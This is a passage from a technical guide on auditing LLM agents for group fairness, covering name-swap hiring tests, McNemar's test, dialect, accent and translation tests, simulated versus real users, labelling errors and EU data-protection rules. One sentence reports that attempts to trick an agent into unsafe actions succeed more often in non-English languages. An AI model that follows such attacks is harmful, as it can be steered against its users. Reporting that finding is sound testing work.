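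*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) applied both metrics to software that grades call-centre employees. The software reads a call transcript, answers questions such as whether the employee greeted the customer, and writes coaching notes. Its answers can affect pay and promotion. The researchers gave 3,000 real transcripts to 18 language models and varied 13 details about the employee or the call, such as the employee's gender and the time of day.

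Averaged over all these changes, the flip rate ranged from 5.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0% for Llama 3.2 3B. Accuracy predicted the flip rate poorly. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini both answered about 80% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o-mini's flip rate was 10.9% and GPT-5-mini's was 6.3% at its low reasoning setting. Telling eight models to be fair lowered the flip rate in seven of them, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points.

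The choice of signal also made a difference:

| What changed | Average flip rate |
|---|---|
| Name associated with an ethnic group | 6.0% |
| Name associated with a religion | 6.3% |
| Name and pronouns, to change gender | 6.8% |
| Level of politeness | 6.9% |
| Name plus religious expressions, such as "Inshallah" | 9.2% |
| Name plus ethnic cues, such as a few words of Spanish | 9.7% |
| Coaching notes from earlier reviews | 16.4% |

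Mayilvaghanan and colleagues conclude that models react more to language than to names alone. This is plausible, but extra words can also change what a transcript means. The researchers checked for this with Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected 20% of the ethnic and religious variants. Human reviewers judged 98% of the remaining variants with added cues to be equivalent to the originals.

Some flips would have happened without any edit to the transcript. When the researchers submitted identical transcripts repeatedly, Claude 4 Sonnet's answers changed 1.3% of the time, well below its flip rate of 5.4%. DeepSeek R1's answers changed 9.0% of the time, so its flip rate of nearly 11% is mostly noise. The researchers treat the excess over this baseline as evidence of unfairness. That seems too strong, because changing an employee's gender flipped about as many answers as changing how politely the employee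 spoke, so some models may react to almost any edit. Replacing one man's name with another's would show how many flips a name change causes when the gender stays the same.

The flip rate and the mean absolute score difference don't show which group benefits. Suppose the retailer's agent changes its decision in 60 of 1,000 matched pairs. The flip rate is 6% whether all 60 changes favor Emily or 30 favor Emily and 30 favor Lakisha, but the gap between the groups is 6 percentage points in the first case and zero in the second. Similarly, if Emily gets 78 and Lakisha 70 on one résumé, and the scores are reversed on the next, the mean absolute difference is 8 but the average gap is zero.

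The 30 applicants on each side still have a reason to complain, since each lost an interview because of a change of name. The flip rate therefore comes closer to measuring individual fairness, while the signed gap measures group fairness, so a tester should report both.

### McNemar's test

Gao and colleagues applied the method of Kline, Rose and Walters to 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs in total. Both applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. They gave each model the role of a hiring manager, showed it one applicant at a time, and asked for a yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

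The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. It invited only the applicant with the white-coded name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-coded name in 443. Pairs with matching answers add equally to both groups' selection rates, so the gap depends only on the other 1,396:

gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test asks whether such a split could be due to chance. If names made no difference, each of the 1,396 pairs would be equally likely to favour either applicant, like a coin toss, and each name group would win about 698. Call the two counts b and c. The test statistic is

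χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Subtracting 1 adjusts for comparing whole-number counts with a continuous distribution, which makes the result slightly more cautious. The statistic is 509²/1,396, or 185.6. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 5% of the time, and a value near 185 almost never.

The same calculation for some of the other models gives quite different results:

| Model | Only white-coded name invited | Only Black-coded name invited | Flip rate | Gap in points | McNemar statistic |
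|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 | 185.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 | 143.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | 5.9% | −1.60 | 104.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | −0.14 | 0.6 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 | 0.5 |

A negative gap means the model favours applicants with Black-coded names. GPT-oss-120b changed its answer twice as often as GPT-3.5-turbo but showed no detectable preference for either group. Gemma 4 31B changed its answer least often of all 14 models, but its changes clearly favoured one group.

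McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, which is not quite true when four of them share a job advertisement. Gao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, treating each advertisement as a single unit, and reached the same conclusions.

### A gap that changed direction

Of the 13 models released from 2024 onwards, nine significantly favoured Black-coded names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested on gender favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women most, by 5.8 points.

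Gao and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they first tried to train out bias, then improved. This fits the results for OpenAI's models, which favoured white-coded names in 2023, Black-coded names in 2024 and neither in 2026. But the study did not test the effect of training, and it includes only one model from 2023. Most of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it covers are also small, cheap versions, so these companies' largest models might behave differently.

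Comparisons with human employers also need caution. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 percentage points is larger than the 1.6 points that Gao and colleagues cite for large US companies. But the model invited 91% of all applicants, so its impact ratio was about 0.98, compared with 0.67 in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. The gap looks more serious in the rejection rates, which were about 10% for Black-coded names and 8% for white-coded ones.

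An audit published in November 2026 seems to contradict the finding on gender. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate a salary for each of their 29,808 applications, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. In both roles, every model gave the man's version a higher average estimate, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

The two versions differed in more than the name, though. The researchers had also given men descriptions such as "decisive" and women descriptions such as "empathetic", because real references often differ in this way. To find out which signal mattered, they took 300 résumés and also created the opposite combinations, with a man's name and the wording typical of women, and the reverse. The results for the ordinary recruiter, as a percentage of the average salary estimate for women, were:

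| Model | Effect of name, title and pronouns | Effect of wording | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 (not significant) | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the men's advantage came from the wording. This fits Gao and colleagues' results, in which the same model invited women slightly more often when only the name differed. The DeepSeek results are harder to explain. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women for interviews by 2.1 points, whereas the DeepSeek model in the salary test estimated higher pay for men even when the wording was identical. The two tests may have used different versions, but a model could also invite women more often and suggest lower pay for them. The retailer should therefore test the output it will use, because a test of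 interview decisions won't reveal a problem with salary offers.

### What a name cannot separate

If an agent rejects applicants named Lakisha more often than applicants named Emily, race is only one possible reason. Keita and colleagues cite research by Crabtree and others (2023) showing that people also infer education, income and citizenship from names. A model that has learned the same associations might be responding to the class a name suggests, or treating a Hispanic or Arab name as a sign that the applicant will need a work permit.

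Familiarity is another possible cause. The name Emily appears in far more text than many other names, and language models break uncommon names into more pieces before processing them. Keita and colleagues cite earlier research in which the number of pieces affected the results.

Names also suggest a person's age. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names from 1970s birth records. On a 2026 application for an entry-level job, such a name may suggest an applicant around 50.

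A tester can reduce these problems but not remove them. The tester can use surveys of how people perceive names to choose names that suggest the same social class in each group. To check for assumptions about immigration, the tester can add a line to every application saying the applicant has the right to work and see whether the gap shrinks. Using many names makes the result depend less on the associations of any one name. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names per group and put none on more than 12 résumés.

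Names can signal poverty as well as race, and how much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. If an agent turns down people called Lakisha because it associates the name with poverty, Black applicants lose interviews just as they would if it reacted to race directly. But a developer needs to know the cause to fix the problem, and a researcher should not describe a difference in results between two lists of names as the effect of race alone.

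### Names in other countries

American name lists are designed to signal American groups. They are of little use to an employer in India, where a surname can indicate caste, or in Japan, where the final sound and written character of a first name are strong signs of gender.

The audit *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026) used census data to find surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects. It put these and other surnames on résumés for 14 jobs, using 80 names for each résumé, and had four models score them. It found no statistically significant difference in scores between the two kinds of surname.

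Individual scores did vary. On one software résumé, GPT-oss-120b gave 55 to Pooja Nadar, whose surname belongs to the protected group, and 78 to Pooja Duraisamy. On a legal résumé, Nemotron 3 Ultra gave the higher score to the applicant with the protected surname. Roy and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, and they favor opposite groups, so they are not evidence of caste bias.

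The models may show no overall difference because they ignore caste, or because they do not recognise it from these surnames. When Roy and colleagues asked the models to invent names for people in various jobs, only 8% to 11% of the names were associated with the protected groups, which make up about 29% of the population. So a model can score existing applicants evenly and still underrepresent some groups in the examples it writes.

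Roy and colleagues also tested first names associated with five groups in the United States. Three models showed no significant differences between pairs of groups, but Nemotron 3 Ultra showed 29. For the same surgeon's résumé, it gave a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. This model would have passed if it had been tested only for caste bias.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) ran a Japanese test in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*. Using a study of 15,058 children's names, they chose 12 names for each sex, matched by how common they were, and gave everyone the surname Sato. They converted 60 American-style résumés into the standard Japanese format and asked five models, in Japanese, to score them from 1 to 10. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Telling the models to ignore gender made little difference,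 but removing the name closed nearly all the gap, which is good evidence that the name caused it.

Even local name data can be wrong for the applicants' ages. The children were born between 2008 and 2022, so the oldest would be 18 in 2026. Hoffstedde and colleagues put their names on applications for jobs such as doctor and finance manager. The age mismatch applies to both sexes and probably doesn't explain the gap, but a model might react differently to names from the applicants' own generation.

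### The objection that real applicants are not identical

Varying only the group signal isolates its effect, but the main weakness of a matched set is that it misses the effects of other differences between groups. Real applicants from different groups differ in experience, education, address and much else, and a screening agent may respond to those differences. Suppose the retailer's agent ignores names but marks people down for a gap of several years in their work history. More women than men take such breaks to raise children, so the actual shortlist would contain too few women, but a matched test would find no difference between the sexes.

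Yu, Park and Moon (2026) argue in *PopResume* that inserting names by hand breaks the natural links between a person's group and the rest of the résumé. Their 60,884 artificial résumés cover five occupations and follow US population statistics. Age, sex, race, education and state come from a national survey of employed people, and years of experience come from a second survey. First names match the person's sex and year of birth.

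They then estimate how much of the difference in scores between men and women travels by each of several routes. The total effect is the average score if everyone were a man minus the average score if everyone were a woman. It splits into

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

Yu and colleagues call the indirect route through qualifications (education and experience) "business necessity" and the one through proxies (names and addresses) "redlining", after the practice of refusing loans to people in Black neighbourhoods. The direct effect is what remains when qualifications and proxies do not change. The split between the indirect routes can depend on which one changes first, so they calculate it in both orders and take the average.

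For example, suppose men and women both score 70 on average. The model might take 3 points from men directly, add 4 for their longer experience, and subtract 1 for their names. The total effect is zero, so comparing average scores would not reveal a problem. Yu and colleagues ran 120 evaluations, covering seven models, both sex and race, and résumés with and without photographs. In six evaluations, direct and indirect effects cancelled out this way. In 53, scores depended significantly on both qualifications and proxies.

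Of the 80 evaluations without photographs, 49 showed a direct effect, although the résumés did not state anyone's sex or race. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that models infer these attributes from details such as names and then use them. But an inference from a name should count as an effect through proxies, so the true direct effect should be close to zero. One possible explanation is that the researchers merged some detailed categories into broader ones to make the estimates more stable, which could make part of a proxy's influence look direct.

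Which details count as legitimate is also open to dispute. Yu and colleagues count education as a qualification, but in Griggs v. Duke Power the court ruled against an education requirement because it had too little to do with the job. The researchers acknowledge that other categories may suit other settings. The data also leave out the link between race and first names. Names depend only on sex and age, so a Black woman in this population is no more likely to be called Lakisha than a white woman of the same age.

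Population-based résumés therefore complement matched sets. A matched set provides more direct evidence of whether a name changes a decision, because the tester changes the name and observes the result. PopResume addresses the broader question of where differences between realistic groups of applicants come from, but its answers depend on survey data and on statistical assumptions about how those data fit together. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested whether the method can detect a bias deliberately built into a model.

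## Building test data from real and simulated users

Swapping names works for testing the retailer's screening agent, but it cannot show whether the returns agent correctly interprets requests from customers who write in different ways, because the wording of each request stays the same.

A small difference in wording can cause a misunderstanding. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes an audit of Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, with 720 prompts in several English dialects. Speakers of African American English often leave out "is", as in "This jacket machine washable?" For 25 of 36 prompts like this, Rufus searched for other products instead of answering. Typos also worsened responses more when the prompt was in a minority dialect.

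Testers can get more varied messages from five sources:

| Source | Cost | Realism | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited participants | Pay and recruitment for every conversation | Real wording, but an invented errand | Participants misread the instructions, or too few join from some groups |
| Usage logs | Low for the company that owns them, though outsiders rarely get access | Real customers with real problems | Groups ask for different things, and nobody recorded who belongs to which |
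| Translated tasks | Low, plus checks by native speakers | Real languages, but requests that began in English | The translation loses a detail |
| Dialect rewriting | Very low | Real grammar, used more heavily than most people use it | The text resembles no actual speaker |
| Simulated users | The price of running a second model | Whole conversations, but unusually polite and cooperative ones | The agent looks better than it is, more so for some groups |

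### Recruited participants in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an agent much like the retailer's. They used the simulated shop from τ-bench, but had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer instead of a language model. The agent was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024.

To choose the tasks, the researchers ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o playing both the agent and the customer. They picked 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent failed every time to tasks it completed every time. They removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions and asked participants to write as they normally would. Each participant did two harder tasks and two easier ones, which took 35 to 40 minutes.

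The American participants were white people who said they mostly used Standard American English and Black people who said they mostly used African American Vernacular English, in three age bands. Participants from the other countries were all aged 18 to 34. Each group had about 40 people, except that the researchers could recruit only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 and over. In total, about 340 people took part, for about 210 hours. At $15 an hour, paying participants in a similar study would cost roughly $3,200.

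The agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English in every age band:

| Age | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English | Success gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 |
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.2 |

Each person's four conversations are not independent, so the researchers used generalized estimating equations, a type of regression that accounts for repeated results from the same person. They controlled for age, education, experience with AI, frequency of AI use and task difficulty. The odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English (log odds ratio 0.61, p < 0.001). In the oldest age band, they were about 3.5 times as high (log odds ratio 1.24). But only 88 conversations in that band were with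 speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the true gap could be well above or below 19 points.

The types of error suggest that the agent misunderstood some people's requests. It took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for the other group. It gave the two groups wrong or incomplete information at similar rates, 15.5% and 16.2%.

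Another explanation is that some participants did not follow their instructions. When Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people, they attributed 62% of the failures to the user alone and 24% to the agent alone. They do not split these figures by group, so part of the gap may come from how participants played their roles. Having human employees serve the same participants would help settle this. If the employees also failed more often with one group, the agent would probably not be the only cause.

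The study also cannot separate dialect from race because it left out Black speakers of Standard American English, white speakers of African American Vernacular English, and everyone who said they used a mixture. The published statistics don't show how much dialect people used in their messages. Messages averaged 12.6 words in one group and 12.4 in the other.

Differences between countries were small. The agent succeeded 46.2% of the time with Indian participants, 43.5% with Kenyans and 43.7% with Nigerians, and the regression found no significant differences (all p > 0.49). With about 160 conversations per country, the study could easily have missed a moderate gap. The recruitment platform had few people in Nigeria, so the researchers recruited Nigerian participants through other participants. This group may therefore have been unusually alike.

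### How well simulated users stand in for real ones

Most developers don't want to recruit 340 people every time they change an agent, so they may use simulated users, which can hold thousands of conversations overnight. Simulated users are useful for testing fairness only if the agent's success with them predicts its success with real people, and predicts it about equally well for each group.

Seshadri and colleagues measured the mismatch with an expected calibration error:

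calibration error = sum over difficulty levels of (share of conversations at that level × |success with people − success with simulated users|)

Suppose half the conversations involve easy tasks and half involve hard ones. The agent succeeds on 80% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones with simulated users, but on 60% and 50% with people. The differences are 20 and 10 points, so the calibration error is their average, 15 points.

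Among participants aged 18 to 34, the error was lowest for white Americans:

| Group | Success with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

Across all ages, the error was 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

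Part of the error comes from how the researchers chose tasks. A task that failed five times out of five may well succeed on the sixth attempt, so even a perfect simulator would show some mismatch. The differences between groups are therefore more informative than the errors themselves. Simulated users averaged a 50% success rate across the 18 tasks, which was almost exactly the rate for real speakers of Standard American English but more than 10 points above the rate for real speakers of African American Vernacular English.

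Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated user a local name and city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, but this did not reliably reduce the calibration error. The error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria. The simulated users from different countries showed no obvious differences in language, so it is hard to say what caused the changes.

Simulated users were also too polite. They used words such as "please" and "sorry" in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for people. Telling them to be less polite reduced the error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English.

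The choice of model to simulate the customer also affects the results. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 in that role, the same agent's success rate on all 115 shop tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9%, a difference nearly as large as the dialect gap. A tester who simulated each group with a different model could therefore mistake a difference between the models for a difference between the groups.

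### Newer agents and better simulators

GPT-4o is several generations old, and a newer agent may understand more varied English. In the closest repeat, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 Americans completed 165 shop and airline tasks from τ-bench with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers compared the results with those from 31 simulated users, each based on a different model. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The researchers treated their participants, 66% of them white, as one population, so the results do not show whether the dialect gap has shrunk. The 11-point gap is good evidence that such gaps can occur, but a poor estimate of the gap for an agent that a company would buy today.

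The conversations help explain why simulated users make the task easier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and said it did not remember the order number. Among messages written by people, 29% were three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. An agent that struggles with fragments would look fine in the simulation but fail customers who write that way.

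This is difficult to correct with instructions. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but then expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did. Its overall similarity score, which compares it with people, fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Training a model specifically to play the user may work better. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators saw one conversation with a real user and one with a simulated user, and tried to pick the real one. They were right more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the user, but only 49.5% of the time with the specially trained model, which is no better than guessing. The simulated conversations were realistic by this measure, but that does not show that the simulator represents any particular group, because a conversation can look human without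 being typical of, say, older speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Another approach is to describe how the simulated user writes instead of who the user is. *Back in Style* (2026) tests this by replacing adjectives and demographic labels with a specification of linguistic style. This makes simulated users easier to check in fairness testing, because a tester can see whether the messages contain the specified features, while it is hard to judge whether a model is convincingly "from Nairobi". The tester still needs examples from real speakers to know which features to specify.

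τ-Trait, an extension of τ-bench by He, Kumar and colleagues (2025), varies the customer's temperament. Their paper is called *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*. Impatience is not a group attribute, so a failure with impatient customers becomes evidence about group fairness only if some groups sound impatient to the agent more often than others. Short, blunt messages might have this effect, for instance when customers write in a second language.

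### Rewriting requests in another dialect

A tester can also rewrite the same request in several dialects. The correct outcome is the same for every version, which is the main advantage of a matched set, and rewriting costs almost nothing once the software for it exists.

In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) did this for assistants that answer questions about email and carry out office tasks. Their software applied grammatical features that linguists have documented for each variety of English and left names, times and addresses unchanged. They also used a language model to rewrite requests in different styles, such as formal or indirect (hinting at what the user wants instead of asking for it).

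With GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model from the generation before GPT-6, the changes in success were as follows, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result:

| Version of the request | Email questions | ToolTalk (conversations with tools) | WorkBench (office email tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original success rate | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
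| Colloquial Singapore English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |

Dialect still affects a fairly recent model, at least in this artificial form. Every variety reduced accuracy on email questions, but only Singapore English made a significant difference in all three tests.

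Some of the dialect effect may be a reaction to any change from the benchmark's original wording. Formal wording lowered success on ToolTalk about as much as Indian English did, and even a shorter version of the request lowered it by 9 points. A tester should include a plain rewording in standard English and measure how much further success falls with the dialect version.

The software also applied dialect features as densely as it could, which few real writers would do. A language model checked that each dialect version kept the original meaning, but the human check Chen and colleagues report covered only the style versions. They call the dialect versions stress tests and make no claims about how real speakers write. If the agent's score drops on such a test, the retailer has a reason to recruit real speakers before reporting that the agent serves them badly.

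The same method can test decisions about people. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University wrote 260 groups of sentences in four varieties: Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. According to *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026), they had ten models judge the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate, and found that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes.

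The choice of varieties addresses a weakness in earlier comparisons of the two American dialects, which could not show whether a model was reacting to race or to social prestige. Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin suggest the same nationality but differ in prestige. Orji argues that any difference in judgement must come from the dialect, because the sentences mean the same thing. That argument is convincing if the versions are equally clear and formal, which is hard to achieve across four varieties.

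### Accents in speech

If the retailer lets customers phone the returns agent, it also has to test accents. *τ-Voice* (2026) extends this kind of customer service test to spoken conversations with a simulated caller. Voice agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clear audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise and diverse accents. GPT-5 completed 85% when the conversations were in writing. Because the test added noise and accents together, these averages do not show how much of the drop came from accents, or which accents reduced completion most.

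Tests that isolate accent have found smaller and less consistent effects. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared advice given to speakers with six accents. One model, LFM2-Audio, gave its most helpful advice to speakers with a southern British accent and its least helpful to those with an eastern European one. Politeness hardly varied, with 88% of respectfulness comparisons tied, so a test for rudeness alone would have missed the difference. However, when a language model instead picked the best and worst replies from a set, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English.

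Recordings of real people avoid the risk that a synthetic accent doesn't match how anyone speaks. *VIBE* (2026) used such recordings, then repeated its accent test on a second collection with different speakers and sentences. The ranking of models by accent bias was similar both times (correlation 0.76). In the second collection, bias was greatest when speakers asked for advice and smallest in reviews of job candidates. That collection had only 24 speakers, so one person's unusual voice could noticeably affect the result for an accent. Having several speakers per accent read the same request makes this less likely.

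### Translated tasks

In *MAPS*, Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) translated 805 agent tasks from English into 11 other languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Spanish. The tasks come from four existing benchmarks, which cover everyday research questions (GAIA), mathematics (MATH), software bugs (SWE-bench) and attempts to trick an agent into unsafe actions. Google Translate produced the first version, and a language model then checked and improved it. Web pages, code and other materials stayed in English, as they would for many real users.

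Translating a task lowered the agent's success rate more when more of the task was in ordinary language. On GAIA, the agent succeeded 47.4% of the time in English and 35.8% on average in the other languages. The average drop was only 0.1 points for mathematics and 1.3 for software bugs, where much of the input is formulas or code. The agent was also more vulnerable to attacks in other languages, where they succeeded 47.3% of the time, compared with 32.7% in English. The GAIA results came from OpenAI's older model o1, but a repeat with GPT-5-mini still found a drop of about 10 points.

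A bad translation can make an agent look worse than it is. Native speakers checked 2,200 of the translated tasks and judged that 94.2% were still answerable. If the agent failed all of the other 5.8%, but would have solved them at its English rate with good translations, they would account for less than 3 of the 11.6 points lost on GAIA.

Hofman and colleagues also translated the tasks back into English before giving them to the agent, which raised its success rate on GAIA by 6 points, to 42%. They take the remaining gap as a sign of deeper limits in the agent's reasoning across languages. But the agent was reading English by then, so the gap seems at least as likely to come from details lost in the two translations. The 6-point gain is better evidence that the agent had trouble with the other languages, and it suggests that the retailer could improve its service by translating customers'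 messages first.

Translated tasks also miss differences in how people write and what they ask for. A customer in Mumbai may write Hindi in Latin letters, mix in English words and ask about a payment method that the shop in the original task doesn't offer. Native speakers can add such requests, but these have no matching English version for comparison.

### Usage logs

Real conversations contain the fragments, typos and mixed languages that the other sources struggle to reproduce. But comparing groups' success rates directly can mislead, because the groups may bring different problems. Suppose the agent completes 95% of simple returns and 70% of complicated ones, whoever the customer is. If 20% of group A's returns are complicated and 40% of group B's are, the success rates will be 90% and 85%. The 5-point gap would matter to the retailer, but the agent would not have treated the groups differently.

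Logs can also hide a gap, because customers who gave up on the agent months ago no longer appear in them. And a log rarely contains the correct outcome, so somebody has to work out what the agent should have done.

Logs are more useful as a source of wording. The retailer could collect the ways customers ask to return something, remove personal details, and write test tasks that use those phrasings and have a known correct outcome. It would still need to know which phrasings are typical of which groups.

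### Finding out who belongs to which group

Asking people is usually the most accurate way to find out which group they belong to. Seshadri and colleagues asked participants whether their everyday English was mostly Standard American English, mostly African American Vernacular English, or a mixture, with "not sure" as a fourth choice. But a person who speaks African American Vernacular English at home may still write standard English to a shop, so the answer describes the person better than it describes the message. Some real customers will also refuse to answer, and they may differ from those who agree.

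A company that cannot ask customers their race can estimate it from their surnames and addresses. A common method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose half the people with a customer's surname are Black and half are white. If Black people are three times as likely as white people to live in the customer's neighbourhood, the odds that the customer is Black rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. Labelling every such customer as Black would be wrong for one in four.

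Annotators can instead read messages or listen to recordings and judge the dialect. This suits a test of language better than a test of race, because they judge the same words the agent has to understand. But they may recognise only the strongest examples of a dialect and label everything else as standard.

Labelling errors usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose 500 customers belong to group A and 500 to group B, with true success rates of 90% and 80%. If the tester mislabels 20% of each group at random, one in five people under each label belongs to the other group. The measured rates become 88% and 82%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. In general,

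measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

where a is the share of people with label A who really belong to group A, and b is the same share for group B. If the labels are no better than random, a + b equals 1 and the gap disappears.

Labeling errors distort the measured gap more when one group is much smaller than the other. If group A has 900 people, group B has 100, and the tester mislabels 10% of each group, then 90 people from group B and 90 from group A get label B. Half the people with that label are in the wrong group, and the measured gap is 4.9 points, less than half the true gap.

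The formula assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to how well the agent serves someone. If they are related, the measured gap can be larger than the true one. Suppose group A again has 500 people and a success rate of 90%. Annotators miss 100 members of group B who write standard English and also have a success rate of 90%. The other 400 have a rate of 77.5%. Group B's true rate is 80%, but its measured rate is 77.5%, which makes the gap 12.5 points instead of 10. A tester can look for both problems by asking a sample of people directly and comparing their answers with the labels.

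### EU rules on sensitive data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to special categories of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. An organisation may process them only on limited grounds, such as a person's explicit consent. Sex, age and language are not special categories. Estimating race instead of asking does not avoid these restrictions, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that they can apply to data that reveal a sensitive characteristic only indirectly.

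Recruited participants can consent, and invented customers have no personal data, so the difficulty arises mainly with real customers and job applicants.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, included an exception for detecting and correcting bias. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that it covered only providers of high-risk systems. A provider is the company that develops a system, and hiring software generally counts as high-risk. The developer of a screening agent could therefore use the exception, but a retailer that bought the agent could not. Neither could use it for an ordinary returns agent. The provider also had to show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Seshadri and colleagues' results on simulated users would help a company make that argument.

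In July 2026 the EU widened the exception through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new Article 4a allows the use of special categories of data to detect and correct bias on an exceptional basis, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It covers both providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) and is no longer limited to high-risk systems. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* adds that the processing must be strictly necessary. The retailer could now rely on Article 4a to test both of its agents if it meets the conditions. But if it can measure a gap with invented customers or consenting participants, it would struggle to argue that it needs to know its real customers' ethnicity.

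Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) records that the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law also postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. Those for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules now start on 2 August 2028. Companies therefore gained wider permission to test for bias well before many of them must do so.

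In a joint opinion of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which represents national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor raised concerns about the exception, which was then still a proposal. They supported making the AI Act easier to apply but insisted that this must not weaken the protection of personal data. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues that the final law weakens or complicates the safeguards on special categories of data. People from minorities have reasons to support or oppose the change, because records of ethnicity can reveal discrimination against them, but anyone who steals or misuses the records can also use them to discriminate.

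The rules may change again. A separate proposal on data and privacy was still in the legislative process in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

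## Telling a real gap from noise

Suppose the retailer's returns agent succeeds in 50 of 100 tasks for one group of customers and 40 of 100 for another, a gap of 10 percentage points. If the agent served both groups equally well, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in six.

### How many tasks to run

Power is the probability that a test detects a gap of a stated size if the gap exists. Testers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. If two separate groups of customers each bring their own tasks, the test needs this many completed tasks per group:

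n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

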